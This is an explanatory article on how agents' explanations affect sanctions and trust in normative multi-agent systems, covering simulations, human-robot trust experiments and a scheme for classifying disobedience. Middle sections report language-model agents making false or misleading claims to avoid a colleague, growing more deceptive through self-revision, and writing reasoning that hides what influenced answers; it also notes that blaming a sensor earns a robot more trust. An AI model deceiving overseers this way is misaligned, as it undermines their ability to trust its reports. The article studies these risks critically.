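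The rules have to cover nearly every case, including the exceptions. Alcaraz points out that people often have to write these by hand, and that finding the reasons for exceptions can be harder than stating the norms. A supervisor that relies on the taxi's faulty map will repeat the taxi's mistake, and may then give a clear, logical argument that the taxi's speed was lawful.

Speed may matter too. The Pac-Man supervisor rarely had more than 50 rules. It took about 1 millisecond to check the moves, and another 46 when none complied. A taxi at 50 km/h travels about 60 centimetres in 46 milliseconds, and a full traffic code would probably take longer to check.

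Enforcement by the agents themselves suits systems that no single owner controls, and norms whose penalties should depend on an agent's record or circumstances. But some of the agents must be able to detect violations, choose suitable sanctions and apply them. A filling plant could reasonably use both designs, with a hard block to stop a valve from opening when no bottle is beneath it, and sanctions for slightly underfilled bottles.

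## Phone agents that explain why they rang

Often only the agent that broke a norm knows the circumstances, so other agents can consider them when deciding on a sanction only if it reports them. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) simulated agents that report their circumstances and use each other's reports to decide whether to sanction.

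Each agent manages one person's phone and decides whether it rings or stays silent when a call arrives. Its inputs are the owner's location (home, a party, a meeting, a library or an emergency room), the caller's relationship to the owner (relative, friend, colleague or stranger) and whether the call is urgent, which makes 40 possible situations. The agents of people nearby can sanction it if they disagree with its choice, much as people in a meeting might scowl.

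Each learning agent has its own norms, in the form "if the call is urgent, ring", and judges other agents by them. There is no official list. Norms often conflict, so an agent may have to break one to follow another.

### One call and two bystanders

Suppose Alice is in a meeting when a relative calls about something urgent. Bob and Charlie are in the room. The norms below follow the paper's example, but the values are invented.

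| Norm | Alice's agent | Bob's agent | Charlie's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring for an urgent call | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ring for a relative | 0.3 | doesn't hold it | doesn't hold it |
| Stay silent in a meeting | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ringing against silence | 0.9 against 0.7 | 0.8 against 0.5 | 0.4 against 0.6 |

1. Alice's agent finds the norms that apply and adds up their values. Ringing gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and silence gets 0.7, so the phone rings.
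2. Bob's agent detects a phone ringing in a meeting. It doesn't know who is calling or why, so the only norm it can apply is the one requiring silence. Without an explanation, it would sanction Alice's agent.
3. Alice's agent sends its explanation, which consists of the two norms that supported ringing.
4. Bob's agent ignores the norm about relatives, because it doesn't hold that norm. It repeats the sum with its own values and gets 0.8 for ringing and 0.5 for silence. It would have rung too, so it accepts the explanation and imposes no sanction.
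5. Charlie's agent does the same sum, gets 0.4 for ringing and 0.6 for silence, rejects the explanation and sanctions Alice's agent.

The explanation is a justification, and observers accept it only if they would have done the same thing. This test is demanding because it doesn't allow an observer to consider Alice's priorities reasonable but different from its own.

### How the agents get their norms

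A norm's value combines two numbers that the agent learns: the reward it predicts from following the norm, and the norm's fitness, which measures how accurate those predictions have been. After each call, the agent adds up the resulting payoffs and sanctions. It then moves the prediction of every norm that supported its choice a tenth of the way towards that total:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.1 × (reward − old prediction)

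To illustrate the reinforcement learning, suppose the 0.6 for urgent calls is a predicted reward of 2 multiplied by a fitness of 0.3, and the 0.3 for relatives is 1.5 multiplied by 0.2. These numbers are also invented. In the paper's payoffs, Alice and her caller each gain 1 when she answers an urgent call from a relative. A bystander in the meeting gains 1 if their agent accepts the explanation and loses 1 otherwise. If Alice's agent counts everyone's payoff equally, it gets a reward of 3 when Bob is the only bystander and 1 when Charlie is.

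One rejection by Charlie's agent lowers the two predictions to 1.9 and 1.45, and the total for ringing from 0.9 to 0.86. If the fitness values stayed the same, the seventh rejection in a row would bring the total just below 0.7, and the phone would stay silent at the next such call.

The agents start with no norms. When an agent has too few norms for a situation, it makes one up by combining randomly chosen facts about the situation with a random action. The new norm may be sensible, or it may be silly, such as "stay silent if a relative calls urgently".

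A genetic algorithm then creates new norms from the better ones. It randomly draws 30% of the norms that supported the latest action and takes the fittest two as parents. To make two offspring, it swaps conditions between the parents, then adds or drops some at random. For example, dropping a condition might turn "ring if a friend calls urgently" into "ring if the call is urgent". A general norm can replace a more specific one if it predicts rewards better. Each agent keeps at most 30 norms and tends to delete the least fit.

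Explanations influence what an agent learns by changing the sanctions and payoffs that follow its choices. The method has no step for copying another agent's norms. Agrawal and colleagues consider a norm to have emerged when at least 90% of agents comply with it.

### What the explanations changed

The researchers compared agents that learn and explain with agents that learn but can't explain, and with agents that follow a fixed list of norms and choose randomly when the norms conflict. They ran each version eight times, for 10,000 steps, in pragmatic, considerate, selfish and mixed societies. Pragmatic agents give everyone's payoff equal weight, considerate agents count only other people's, and selfish agents count only their own. The mixed society is half pragmatic, a quarter considerate and a quarter selfish.

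Cohesion is the share of interactions in which the agents affected by an action think it complies with the norms. Goal satisfaction, which the paper calls social experience, is a weighted sum of the payoffs to the person called, the caller and the bystanders.

| Society | Cohesion: fixed norms | Learning only | Learning and explaining | Goal satisfaction: fixed norms | Learning only | Learning and explaining |
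|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 27% | 56% | 89% | 0.68 | 1.21 | 1.94 |
| Considerate | 27% | 70% | 77% | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| Mixed | 27% | 58% | 78% | 0.67 | 1.12 | 1.76 |
| Selfish | 27% | 49% | 68% | 0.68 | 1.10 | 1.55 |

Agents that gave explanations did better on both measures in every society. The standardised effects are enormous, mainly because repeated runs of the same program hardly differ. Comparing cohesion in the two learning versions of the pragmatic society, for example, gives a Cohen's d of 111. The size of these effects is therefore weak evidence of how much explanations would help people.

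Pragmatic agents that couldn't explain themselves learned to ring for urgent calls, for calls from people they knew, and for calls at home or in an emergency room. Those that could explain themselves learned to ring for every call. Explanations here eliminated the norm of silence in meetings, rather than adding an exception for urgent calls as one might have expected.

The payoffs probably account for much of this. For example, a colleague might make a casual call to someone in a meeting with one bystander. If the phone rings without an explanation, the caller and the person called gain 0.5 each and the bystander loses 1, for a total of 0. Silence is worth 0.5 in total, so the phone should stay silent. But if the bystander's agent accepts an explanation, the bystander gains 1 from the ringing, as much as from an undisturbed meeting, and the total rises to 2. Observers accept whatever they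 would do themselves, so every agent that learns to ring also makes ringing more acceptable.

A good reason might make an interruption less annoying, but it's hard to believe it makes the interruption as pleasant as silence. Agrawal and colleagues repeated their simulations with a second set of payoffs and got similar results. That set gives bystanders the same gain from an accepted explanation, so it doesn't test this assumption.

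Ringing for every call isn't even the best norm by the model's own payoffs. When a stranger makes a casual call to someone in a meeting with one bystander, ringing is worth 0 in total if everyone expects it, whereas silence would be worth 2 if everyone expected silence.

In the selfish society, the same two norms emerged with and without explanations: ring for urgent calls, and ignore casual calls from strangers. Yet explanations raised cohesion from 49% to 68%. Probably the agents' conduct changed little, and the observers judged it more favourably once they recognised what they would have done themselves.

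### Revealing the context

*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) had already simulated phone agents that report facts instead of norms. When a phone rings in a meeting, its agent tells the bystanders' agents who is calling and whether the call is urgent. Each bystander's agent then uses its own record of past calls to work out what it would have done in that situation, and sanctions the phone's agent if it would have chosen differently.

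The simulations ran for 3,000 steps with 250 or 1,000 agents. In pragmatic societies, when agents revealed the context, cohesion reached 82% to 83% and goal satisfaction was about 2.2. When agents only learned from sanctions, cohesion was 61% to 64% and goal satisfaction was about 1.2. When they followed fixed norms, cohesion was about 52% and goal satisfaction was about 0.5. Selfish societies did almost as well as pragmatic ones.

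Considerate societies did badly. Revealing the context only raised cohesion from 41% to 48% and goal satisfaction from −0.33 to −0.14. These agents gave so much weight to the bystanders that they ignored calls they should have answered. Considerate agents did much better in the 2022 simulation, perhaps because they also gave full weight to the caller.

The 2018 comparison changes more than one thing at a time. Agents that only learned from sanctions still judged others by the fixed list, while agents that revealed their context judged others by experience. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better judging rather than from the revealed context. An accepted deviation also turned a bystander's loss into a gain, as in the later paper.

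When Agrawal and colleagues compared the two designs, both had cohesion of about 74% after 3,000 steps. Agents that explained themselves with norms decided about 50 times faster, because they didn't have to search a record of past calls. They also left about a fifth of the context undisclosed. However, neither design lets an agent choose which reasons to share, which agents can do in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024).

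Other researchers have also added communication to sanctions. According to *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), Tzeng and colleagues found that telling and hinting enforced norms faster than sanctions alone. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) studies how norms emerge among language models that discuss what they expect of each other while playing a game about contributing to a common pool. Not every such system uses explanations, though. Ye and Steinhardt instruct the judge that sets their standard for violations to consider only the norms and the agent's recent actions, without making assumptions about the wider context, so it would treat Alice's urgent call like any other call.

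### Whether the explanations are true

In both simulations, agents report their reasons truthfully because the program builds each report from the same data it used to make the decision, and an agent cannot substitute a better-sounding reason. Observers therefore have good grounds for believing these agents, which they wouldn't have for believing most agents.

An explanation may not give the real reason the phone rang. While learning, the agents in the 2022 simulation sometimes choose an action at random to see what happens. If a random choice makes the phone ring, the explanation still lists the norms that support ringing, even though those norms didn't produce the choice.

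The explanation also leaves out the norms against the agent's choice and the value of each norm. In the invented example, Alice's agent would have kept the phone silent if the caller had not been a relative, because urgency was worth 0.6 and silence 0.7. Bob's agent accepted the explanation because of the urgency alone, which wouldn't have been enough for Alice's agent to ring.

An honest report can also be wrong, for example if Alice's phone mistakenly marks a sales call as urgent. The simulations contain no such errors, so they don't show how observers should treat an agent with a false belief.

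### If a false explanation could avert a sanction

Ajmeri and colleagues leave deception to future work. They suggest that white lies might protect privacy, for example when a father says that his son is in hospital rather than in drug rehabilitation. The father arguably has a good reason to take the call either way. A false claim that a call is urgent does more damage, because the observer's decision may depend on it.

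If the agents could choose what to report, the learning rule would reinforce lying, because it reinforces any action that brings a payoff. For example, Alice might get a casual call from a colleague while in a meeting with Bob. If her agent rings and explains itself honestly, Bob's agent rejects the explanation and the total payoff is 0. If her agent stays silent, the payoff is 0.5. If it rings and falsely claims that the call is urgent, Bob's agent accepts the explanation and the total payoff is 2.

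The simulation would record this as progress, because Bob's agent perceives the ringing as compliant, which raises cohesion, and Bob gains 1, which raises goal satisfaction. Neither measure can distinguish a society of honest agents from one of convincing liars.

Selfish agents would have the least reason to lie in this model, because they give no weight to other agents' reactions. They would have more reason to lie if sanctions cost them money. If the fine for ringing in a meeting is 10, a claim of urgency always averts it, and one false claim in ten is detected, the penalty for lying has to be at least 100, by the same calculation used for the speeding fine. The caller's agent could often confirm whether a call was urgent, but a friend might back up the lie. Some systems would need an institution to validate the claims.

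Without checks, the explanations would eventually stop working. If one call in five is urgent and every agent claims urgency every time, only one claim in five is true. Observers that learn this will give the claims little weight, and agents with real emergencies will face sanctions again.

Experiments suggest that language models would take advantage of such a system. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), language-model agents divided up work for employees of a simulated company. Two employees had privately refused to work with a colleague because of repeated harassment. Their agents had instructions to keep private messages confidential, but another agent kept asking what the real obstacle was. Nobody told the agents to lie, and they could have declined to give a reason.

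The main analysis covers 140 agents built on seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published. Of these agents, 135 tried to avoid the colleague. Among those 135, 41 made false claims, such as that their employee was especially well suited to the other task, and 20 of the 41 had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false. Another 66 misled the others using only true statements. Instructing agents never to lie made no real difference, as 28 of 100 agents made false claims in one condition and 30 of 100 did in the other.

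These agents were under unusual pressure, because the true reason was confidential and the researchers had designed the situation so that honesty had a downside. The researchers don't claim that the rates would be the same elsewhere. The agents were also trying to protect someone, which is a better motive than avoiding a fine. Still, the result shows that a language model's explanation can't be trusted the way a phone agent's can, because the model composes it separately from the decision.

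Learning could make the problem worse. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts from a client that saw only their public statements. Models that revised their own strategy after a round tended to become more deceptive. In a version that allowed deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% as its false claims increased. The agents revised their strategy only once, which isn't enough to support the paper's claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

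Checking the facts would catch only some misleading explanations. In a second experiment by Taraz and colleagues, an agent could accept a movable four o'clock meeting and then cite it as the reason its employee couldn't meet a colleague the employee wanted to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in eight runs out of ten, while Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each did so in at most two. Anyone who checked the employee's calendar would have found the meeting there. The researchers could tell that the excuse was misleading because the agents usually asked to move the meeting in a version where the employee had no wish to avoid the colleague.

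## How much an agent should reveal to be believed

The phone agents had no choice about which reasons to report. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, by Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, introduces Exanna, a design that lets agents withhold some of their reasons. In its simulation of a pandemic, two hundred agents move between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decide whether to wear a mask when they meet another agent. Half the agents value only health, and the other half value only freedom, which here means following their own preference about masks.

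An agent can't see another's estimate of the infection risk or its preference about masks, so it learns these facts only from an explanation. In the paper's example, Bella comes to the office without a mask and meets a colleague, Alice. Bella thinks the office is safe, and she also hates masks because they give her eczema. The researchers compared three societies, which differ in what Bella's agent would tell Alice's:

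- In the Share-All society, it reports every fact it has about the situation.
- In the Share-Rules society, it finds the rules that recommended going without a mask and reports the facts they mention.
- In the Exanna society, it starts from the same rules but removes any private fact that has nothing to do with either agent's values.

If Bella and Alice both value health, the Exanna agent reports the low risk and leaves out Bella's dislike of masks. If both value freedom, it reports only the dislike. If one values health and the other freedom, each fact matters to one of them, so the agent reports both. So agents with opposite values, which are the most likely to disagree, reveal the most to each other.

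To judge the explanation, Alice's agent takes the reported facts as true and works out what it would do in Bella's place. It accepts the explanation if going without a mask is the best action under any one of its applicable rules. This test is easier to pass than the phone agents' test, which added up the norms on both sides. A relative's acceptance adds 1 to the explaining agent's payoff and a relative's rejection subtracts 1, while a stranger's reaction counts for a quarter as much.

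### What withholding changed

Each society ran ten times for 30,000 steps. The researchers measured conflict resolution, which is the share of explanations that were accepted, and social experience, which is the average payoff including sanctions.

| Measure | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict resolution | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
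| Private information withheld | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |
| Departure from the agent's own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Sharing only the rules hid almost nothing, probably because an agent reports every rule that supported its choice, and those rules include nearly all the private facts. The 25% for Exanna is about what we would expect if half of all meetings are between agents with the same values and the agent withholds one private fact out of two in those meetings.

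The paper describes both of Exanna's gains as large and statistically significant. The effect sizes it gives for conflict resolution, 1.80 and 3.11, are the same as those for social experience, which looks like a copying error. The rounded figures for conflict resolution imply effects of about 1 and 2 standard deviations. Those still count as large, but only because repeated runs vary so little, as in the phone simulation. In practice, observers accepted two more explanations in every hundred.

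Withholding information seems to have raised acceptance partly by leaving agents with fewer violations to explain, which is a respectable way to reduce conflict but poor evidence that shorter explanations are more convincing. Exanna agents drew more negative sanctions than the others at first, and the freedom-loving ones then learned to give way. Their average departure from their own goals was 0.09, compared with 0.06 in the other two societies, and their payoff from their own actions was slightly lower. Only Exanna agents developed a norm that those who dislike masks wear them with colleagues at the office.

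The appendices to *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* repeat the comparison with less extreme agents, which give one value a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Conflict resolution was 63% with Exanna and 61% with sharing everything. With five runs per society, this gap could be chance (p = 0.1). Social experience still improved, from 0.53 to 0.65.

Exanna also makes the generous assumptions that each agent knows what the other values and believes whatever it hears. Even without lying, an agent can mislead by choosing facts to suit the listener. Suppose Bella doesn't wear a mask because of her eczema, but tells Alice that the risk is low. This is true, and Alice accepts it because she would also go without a mask at that risk. But if the risk rises next week, Alice will wrongly expect Bella to put on a mask.

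### Explanations given to people

An Exanna observer accepts an agent's explanation only if the observer might have acted the same way. People seem more flexible. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on robots that broke one norm to follow another. Some robots explained only why they had acted. Others gave a justification, which also named the norms and values that the act upheld. Justifications did more to reduce moral disapproval and restore trust, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done. The paper concludes that people blame a robot for the particular act but still credit it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

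A justification can also backfire. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, put 44 students through two simulated military missions. A virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and warned of explosives. Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. In one mission the partner blamed a sensor that was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. In both it admitted exposing the student to danger. Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on three aspects of trustworthiness, all of which averaged about 4 before the explosion.

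| Rating | Error: after the explosion | Error: after the explanation | Choice: after the explosion | Choice: after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

In the terms used for the taxi, the error explanation is an excuse and the choice explanation is a justification. Students rated the partner's benevolence 1.1 points higher after the excuse than after the justification, a difference of more than one standard deviation. It made no difference whether the partner was a soldier or a robot.

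This is hard to reconcile with the larger experiments, unless it matters whom the act endangers. The partner had put speed ahead of the student's own safety, and people probably find it easier to respect a value when somebody else suffers the consequences. Kox and colleagues also had no condition without an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from a few more minutes without an explosion.

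*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a bare refusal with one that gave a reason. Its 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot that usually came when called. Halfway through, the robot stayed away for 30 seconds to help someone leave the building, out of the players' sight. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The rest were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

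Trust fell in both groups straight after the refusal. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average dropped from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who got no explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who got one. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it. The published test statistic implies about a 71% chance that a randomly chosen player who got the explanation would report more trust at the end than one who didn't, counting ties as half. An experiment that measured trust only straight after the refusal would have missed most of this benefit.

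The results of a longer questionnaire, given to players before and after the game, are less encouraging. Scores started at about 71 and fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. The two drops are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant.

Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared trying to repair trust with not trying. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood considers it too small to matter in practice, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. The pooled result deserves more weight than the striking figures from experiments with around 40 people, because small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

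### Whether more detail helps

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that had failed to make a delivery could respond in several ways, including with a short or a long explanation. The long explanation was the most likely to restore trust. But it also described what the robot was doing to put things right, so people may have been responding to the remedy rather than the extra detail. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* fits this reading, as it compares an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation and silence after both moral and performance violations, and favours compensation.

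Some details also let people check what a robot tells them. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) links better trust repair after an information-gathering mistake to evidence such as a photograph of the workspace, a confidence score or a chance for users to verify the result. It suggests that older workers respond better to proof, while younger ones may prefer a brief expressive signal. Performance still mattered most. People became less willing to reassign work to the robot after as few as two errors, and more detail is unlikely to restore that willingness.

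These experiments isolate the amount of information less cleanly than the Exanna simulation does. A longer explanation usually differs from a short one in other ways, such as offering a remedy, showing concern or supplying evidence. Telling designers to make agents explain more is therefore poor advice unless it specifies what to add.

### Explanations that persuade without being true

Neither explanation in the military experiment described a real cause. A researcher in the next room controlled the partner, the explosion was scripted, and there was no sensor. Yet after the partner said two sentences about a weak sensor, the students rated its benevolence and integrity almost as high as before the explosion. They were judging a character in a game, which is different from being lied to by a real robot. But the two missions differed systematically only in what the partner said, so the gap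 between the two sets of ratings must come from the wording.

That gives a robot, or its maker, a reason to misreport. A robot that knowingly took the dangerous route would earn more trust by blaming its sensor than by admitting the choice. The students could hear their partner over a headset but couldn't question it and had no sensor log to inspect. Similarly, the firefighting players' robot happened to give a true explanation, but they would have received the same message, and presumably trusted it as much, if there had been nobody to evacuate.

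Shifting the blame can also preserve trust. In the delivery study, denying the mistake was the most effective way to keep trust high, because people attributed the failure to something else. The researchers advise against a denial that is deceptive or shifts blame from a robot that is at fault. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot deviated from a person's directions. Blaming external factors repaired trust best, and attributing the failure to the robot's integrity repaired it least.

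False explanations do have limits. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. An explanation also has to be plausible for the agent giving it. In earlier experiments, a robot that offered someone a cookie and $2 explained the offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, considered this implausible for a robot, and report that plausible explanations make people less likely to imagine bad intentions or hidden risks behind such an offer. But plausibility is a weak safeguard, because it depends on what the listener already believes, and a capable liar can choose a story that fits those beliefs.

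### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model composes its explanation separately from its decision, so it can give false reasons without intent to deceive. Researchers can test for this by changing one consideration and checking whether the answer and the stated reasons both change.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Unfaithful accounts were longer on average than faithful ones, so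 length did not indicate faithfulness.

A different test gives much lower rates of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and whether it is smaller. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and justified each answer. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

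The same model looks unreliable on one test and nearly perfect on the other because the tests measure different failures. A model can be perfectly consistent and still omit what influenced its answer. Neither figure measures how often models misreport their reasons in general. All these models are also well over a year old, and answering a quiz is different from defending a decision to break a rule.

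The experiment by Taraz and colleagues, in which agents hid why their employees would not work with a colleague, is closer to that situation. It also separates the reasoning an agent writes for itself from the explanation it gives to others. Half of the lying agents admitted the falsehood in their reasoning, so anyone who could read that reasoning would have learned what the explanation concealed. The other half made no such admission, which could mean that they had convinced themselves or that they didn't write down what they were doing.

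A judge can reasonably use a model's reasoning as evidence against it, much as a court uses an incriminating memo, but reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence in the model's favor.

### Three effects of saying more

Revealing more can make an explanation more persuasive, make it easier to check, or expose a bad reason, and a single added detail may do only one of these. For example, the taxi that sped to earn more fares had a sick passenger on board. It truthfully tells the city that he was ill, but it had started speeding before he felt any pain. It could add any of the following details.

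| Added detail | More persuasive? | Easier to check? | Exposes the bad reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger was grey, sweating and frightened | yes | hardly | no |
| The name of the hospital and the time of arrival | perhaps slightly | yes | no |
| The taxi was already speeding when he fell ill | no, less | yes, from the speed log | yes |

A taxi trying to avoid the fine will offer the first detail, and may offer the second because the hospital will confirm it. It won't volunteer the third, the only one the city could use to predict how the taxi will drive tomorrow with a healthy passenger.

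Exanna chooses facts by whether they matter to the agents' values, which suits the first purpose better than the other two. But if the rule has an exception for medical emergencies, a judge needs the fact that the exception depends on and a way to confirm it. The passenger's appearance, age and medical history add little, and revealing them invades his privacy.

### When being believed counts as evidence

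Suppose one in five speeding taxis is carrying a patient to hospital, and all of those taxis say so. How much the city should believe the claim depends on how many of the other speeding taxis also make it.

| Share of the other speeding taxis that claim an emergency | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% |

The city learns nothing from a claim that everyone makes, as with the phone agents' claims of urgency. How moving the claim sounds doesn't affect its credibility unless true claims tend to sound more moving than false ones, and a language model can probably make both equally moving.

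The city can reduce false claims by detecting more of them. Suppose the fine for speeding is 80, taxis must name the hospital, and calls to hospitals expose half of the false claims. A penalty of 160 for lying is then enough to deter it, but the penalty would have to be 800 if only one false claim in ten were exposed. Naming the hospital helps here even if it makes no explanation more persuasive, because the city can check it.

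Another way is to make false claims expensive. The city could waive the fine only for taxis that went on to an emergency department. A taxi with a real patient was going there anyway, but a liar would have to make a detour, and the lie isn't worth telling if the detour costs more than 80 in time and lost fares. However, this rule would also fine an honest taxi whose passenger felt better on the way and asked to go home.

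Both methods test only whether there was an emergency, so neither can catch a taxi that was speeding for money and happened to have a sick passenger. The passenger's need for a hospital may be enough to excuse this trip, but a decision about the taxi's permit should depend on why it sped. The city can test this by replaying the trip with the same program and map but a healthy passenger, which it couldn't do with a human driver. One replay is enough for a deterministic program, but a language model may act differently each time, so the city would have to run the trip many times with each passenger and compare how often the taxi speeds.

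## Sorting violations: emergencies, protest and plain disobedience

Once it has the taxi's explanation and some way to check it, the city still has to choose a response, such as fining the taxi, waiving the fine or changing the speed limit. The right choice depends on the kind of violation. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure that sorts violations by kind and assigns a different response to each.

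They call an intentional violation disobedience and divide it into four types:

- Direct disobedience: a driverless taxi speeds down an empty street in dry weather to arrive sooner. A house robot with a low battery goes to recharge instead of fetching its owner a third beer, and he may be too drunk to notice.
- Norm exception: a taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency. A robot guide dog refuses to lead its user over a crossing on green, because a car is about to run the red light.
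- Civil disobedience: activists post pictures of female nipples on a platform that bans them, so that it will stop treating images of breastfeeding and breast self-examination as explicit.
- Trolling: a driverless car always exceeds the speed limit, because its owner wants everyone to know that he can afford the fines.

A fifth category is unintentional violations, such as the one by the taxi whose map gave the limit as 70. Four features distinguish the categories.

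| Category | Argument offered | Publicity | Sanction | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | none | hides the act | tries to avoid it | none |
| Norm exception | justification | indifferent | tries to avoid it | the norm will not apply this time |
| Civil disobedience | explanation | wants witnesses | accepts it | the norm will change |
| Trolling | none | wants witnesses | accepts it | the sanctions will change |
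| Unintentional violation | excuse | indifferent | tries to avoid it | none |

Two of these words have narrower meanings here than in the taxi example. Slavkovik and colleagues use "explanation" mainly for the argument of a protester who chose to break a norm and wants it changed.

They also limit "excuse" to cases where obeying was outside the agent's control, and so to unintentional violations. But people make excuses for intentional acts too. The witness who lied under police intimidation did so intentionally, and *The Power of Excuses* also counts stress and a looming deadline as excuses. If the procedure accepted the witness's excuse, it would falsely record her lie as unintentional, even though the milder response might be right.

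### From the camera to the response

The procedure separates two sets of rules. The normative system determines which norms apply and what breaches them. The enforcement policy sets the sanction for each type of violation and the conditions for accepting an argument. The steps for the taxi on its way to hospital are as follows.

1. The camera records 65 km/h in a 50 zone. The city opens a case containing the time, the circumstances, the evidence and whatever the taxi says about the trip. It works out that the limit applied and that the taxi breached it.
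2. If the taxi hasn't given a reason, or the signals in the case conflict, the city tries to fill the gap and notes any change it makes to the file.
3. The taxi claims that its passenger had chest pains. This claim passes if it is relevant to the speeding, fits the taxi's account and doesn't contradict any highly reliable evidence.
4. The enforcement policy allows waivers for medical emergencies, so the city marks the case "breached, waived" and classifies it as an exception.
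5. The city cancels or reduces the fine.

Suppose another taxi makes the same claim while taking a healthy passenger to the airport, and its trip log lists the airport as the destination. The claim fails at step 3, so the case is "breached". The city then goes through the remaining categories in order. An accepted excuse would make the violation unintentional. A public protest, with a reason and a readiness to accept the sanction, would make it civil disobedience. A public violation with no reason and clear signs of provocation would make it trolling. None of these fits, so the violation counts as direct disobedience, the category for all remaining cases. The city fines the taxi and may use the case to improve its monitoring.

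This works because the city can see from the trip log that the claim is false. The minimal test in step 3 requires only that no reliable evidence contradict the claim, so without access to the log, the city would accept the false claim too. The city could require positive proof instead, but it would then fine some taxis that had real emergencies.

A taxi also faces no extra sanction for lying, because the policy attaches sanctions to categories and puts a taxi whose claim fails in the same category as one that made no claim. A calculating taxi would therefore claim an emergency for every violation, unless the city added a separate penalty for false claims.

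The procedure can classify an honest mistake the same way as the lie. Suppose a faulty seat sensor reports that a sleeping passenger's heart has stopped, and the taxi speeds to hospital. Its justification fails because there was no emergency. A human driver could argue that there was an emergency and that, if there wasn't, he had good reason to think so. But each case has only one label for the kind of reason offered, so the procedure treats the taxi as a direct violator unless somebody changes the label from justification to excuse.

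### Why the breach stays on the record

Slavkovik and colleagues prefer that the city waive the hospital taxi's breach rather than write an exception for emergencies into the speed limit. With an exception, the taxi would not have breached the limit at all. A waiver leaves the breach visible even when the city is lenient, and it lets the city change how lenient it is without changing the limit.

A record also makes mistakes easier to correct. If the hospital reports a week later that no patient arrived, the city can reclassify the case, and the file will show the change. The record can also reveal patterns that no single case shows. If a taxi has forty waived breaches in a month, the city has reason to look more closely.

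The procedure generates a record for the people who review the norms only in cases of civil disobedience. That seems a mistake, since forty justified breaches, such as forty hospital runs on one street, would be better evidence of a bad speed limit than one activist's post. Counting waivers by street and sending the totals to the same reviewers would fix this.

A visible breach can also harm an agent that did nothing wrong. An insurer that sees only the number of breaches would charge the taxi that sped to a hospital as much as the one that sped for money. Anyone who uses the record therefore also needs to see which breaches were waived.

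### Protesters, trolls and the weighing of reasons

The platform in the nipple example sanctions protesters by default, as it does direct violators, but it also considers their case for reform. To count as a protester, a user has to declare the protest publicly and accept the sanction, so an activist who appeals against her ban may count as a direct violator. The requirement to accept the sanction follows a tradition in which accepting punishment helps distinguish civil disobedience from ordinary lawbreaking. Slavkovik and colleagues leave out whistleblowers, who sometimes have to stay anonymous.

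Trolls are supposed to be excluded from the reform process, but the filter only catches those that give no reason. If the rich car owner publishes a manifesto against speed limits and willingly pays his fines, he will probably pass as a protester. This does little harm if the reviewers can recognise a bad argument. The bigger problem is that fines don't deter him, because he enjoys paying them, so the city would do better to suspend the car.

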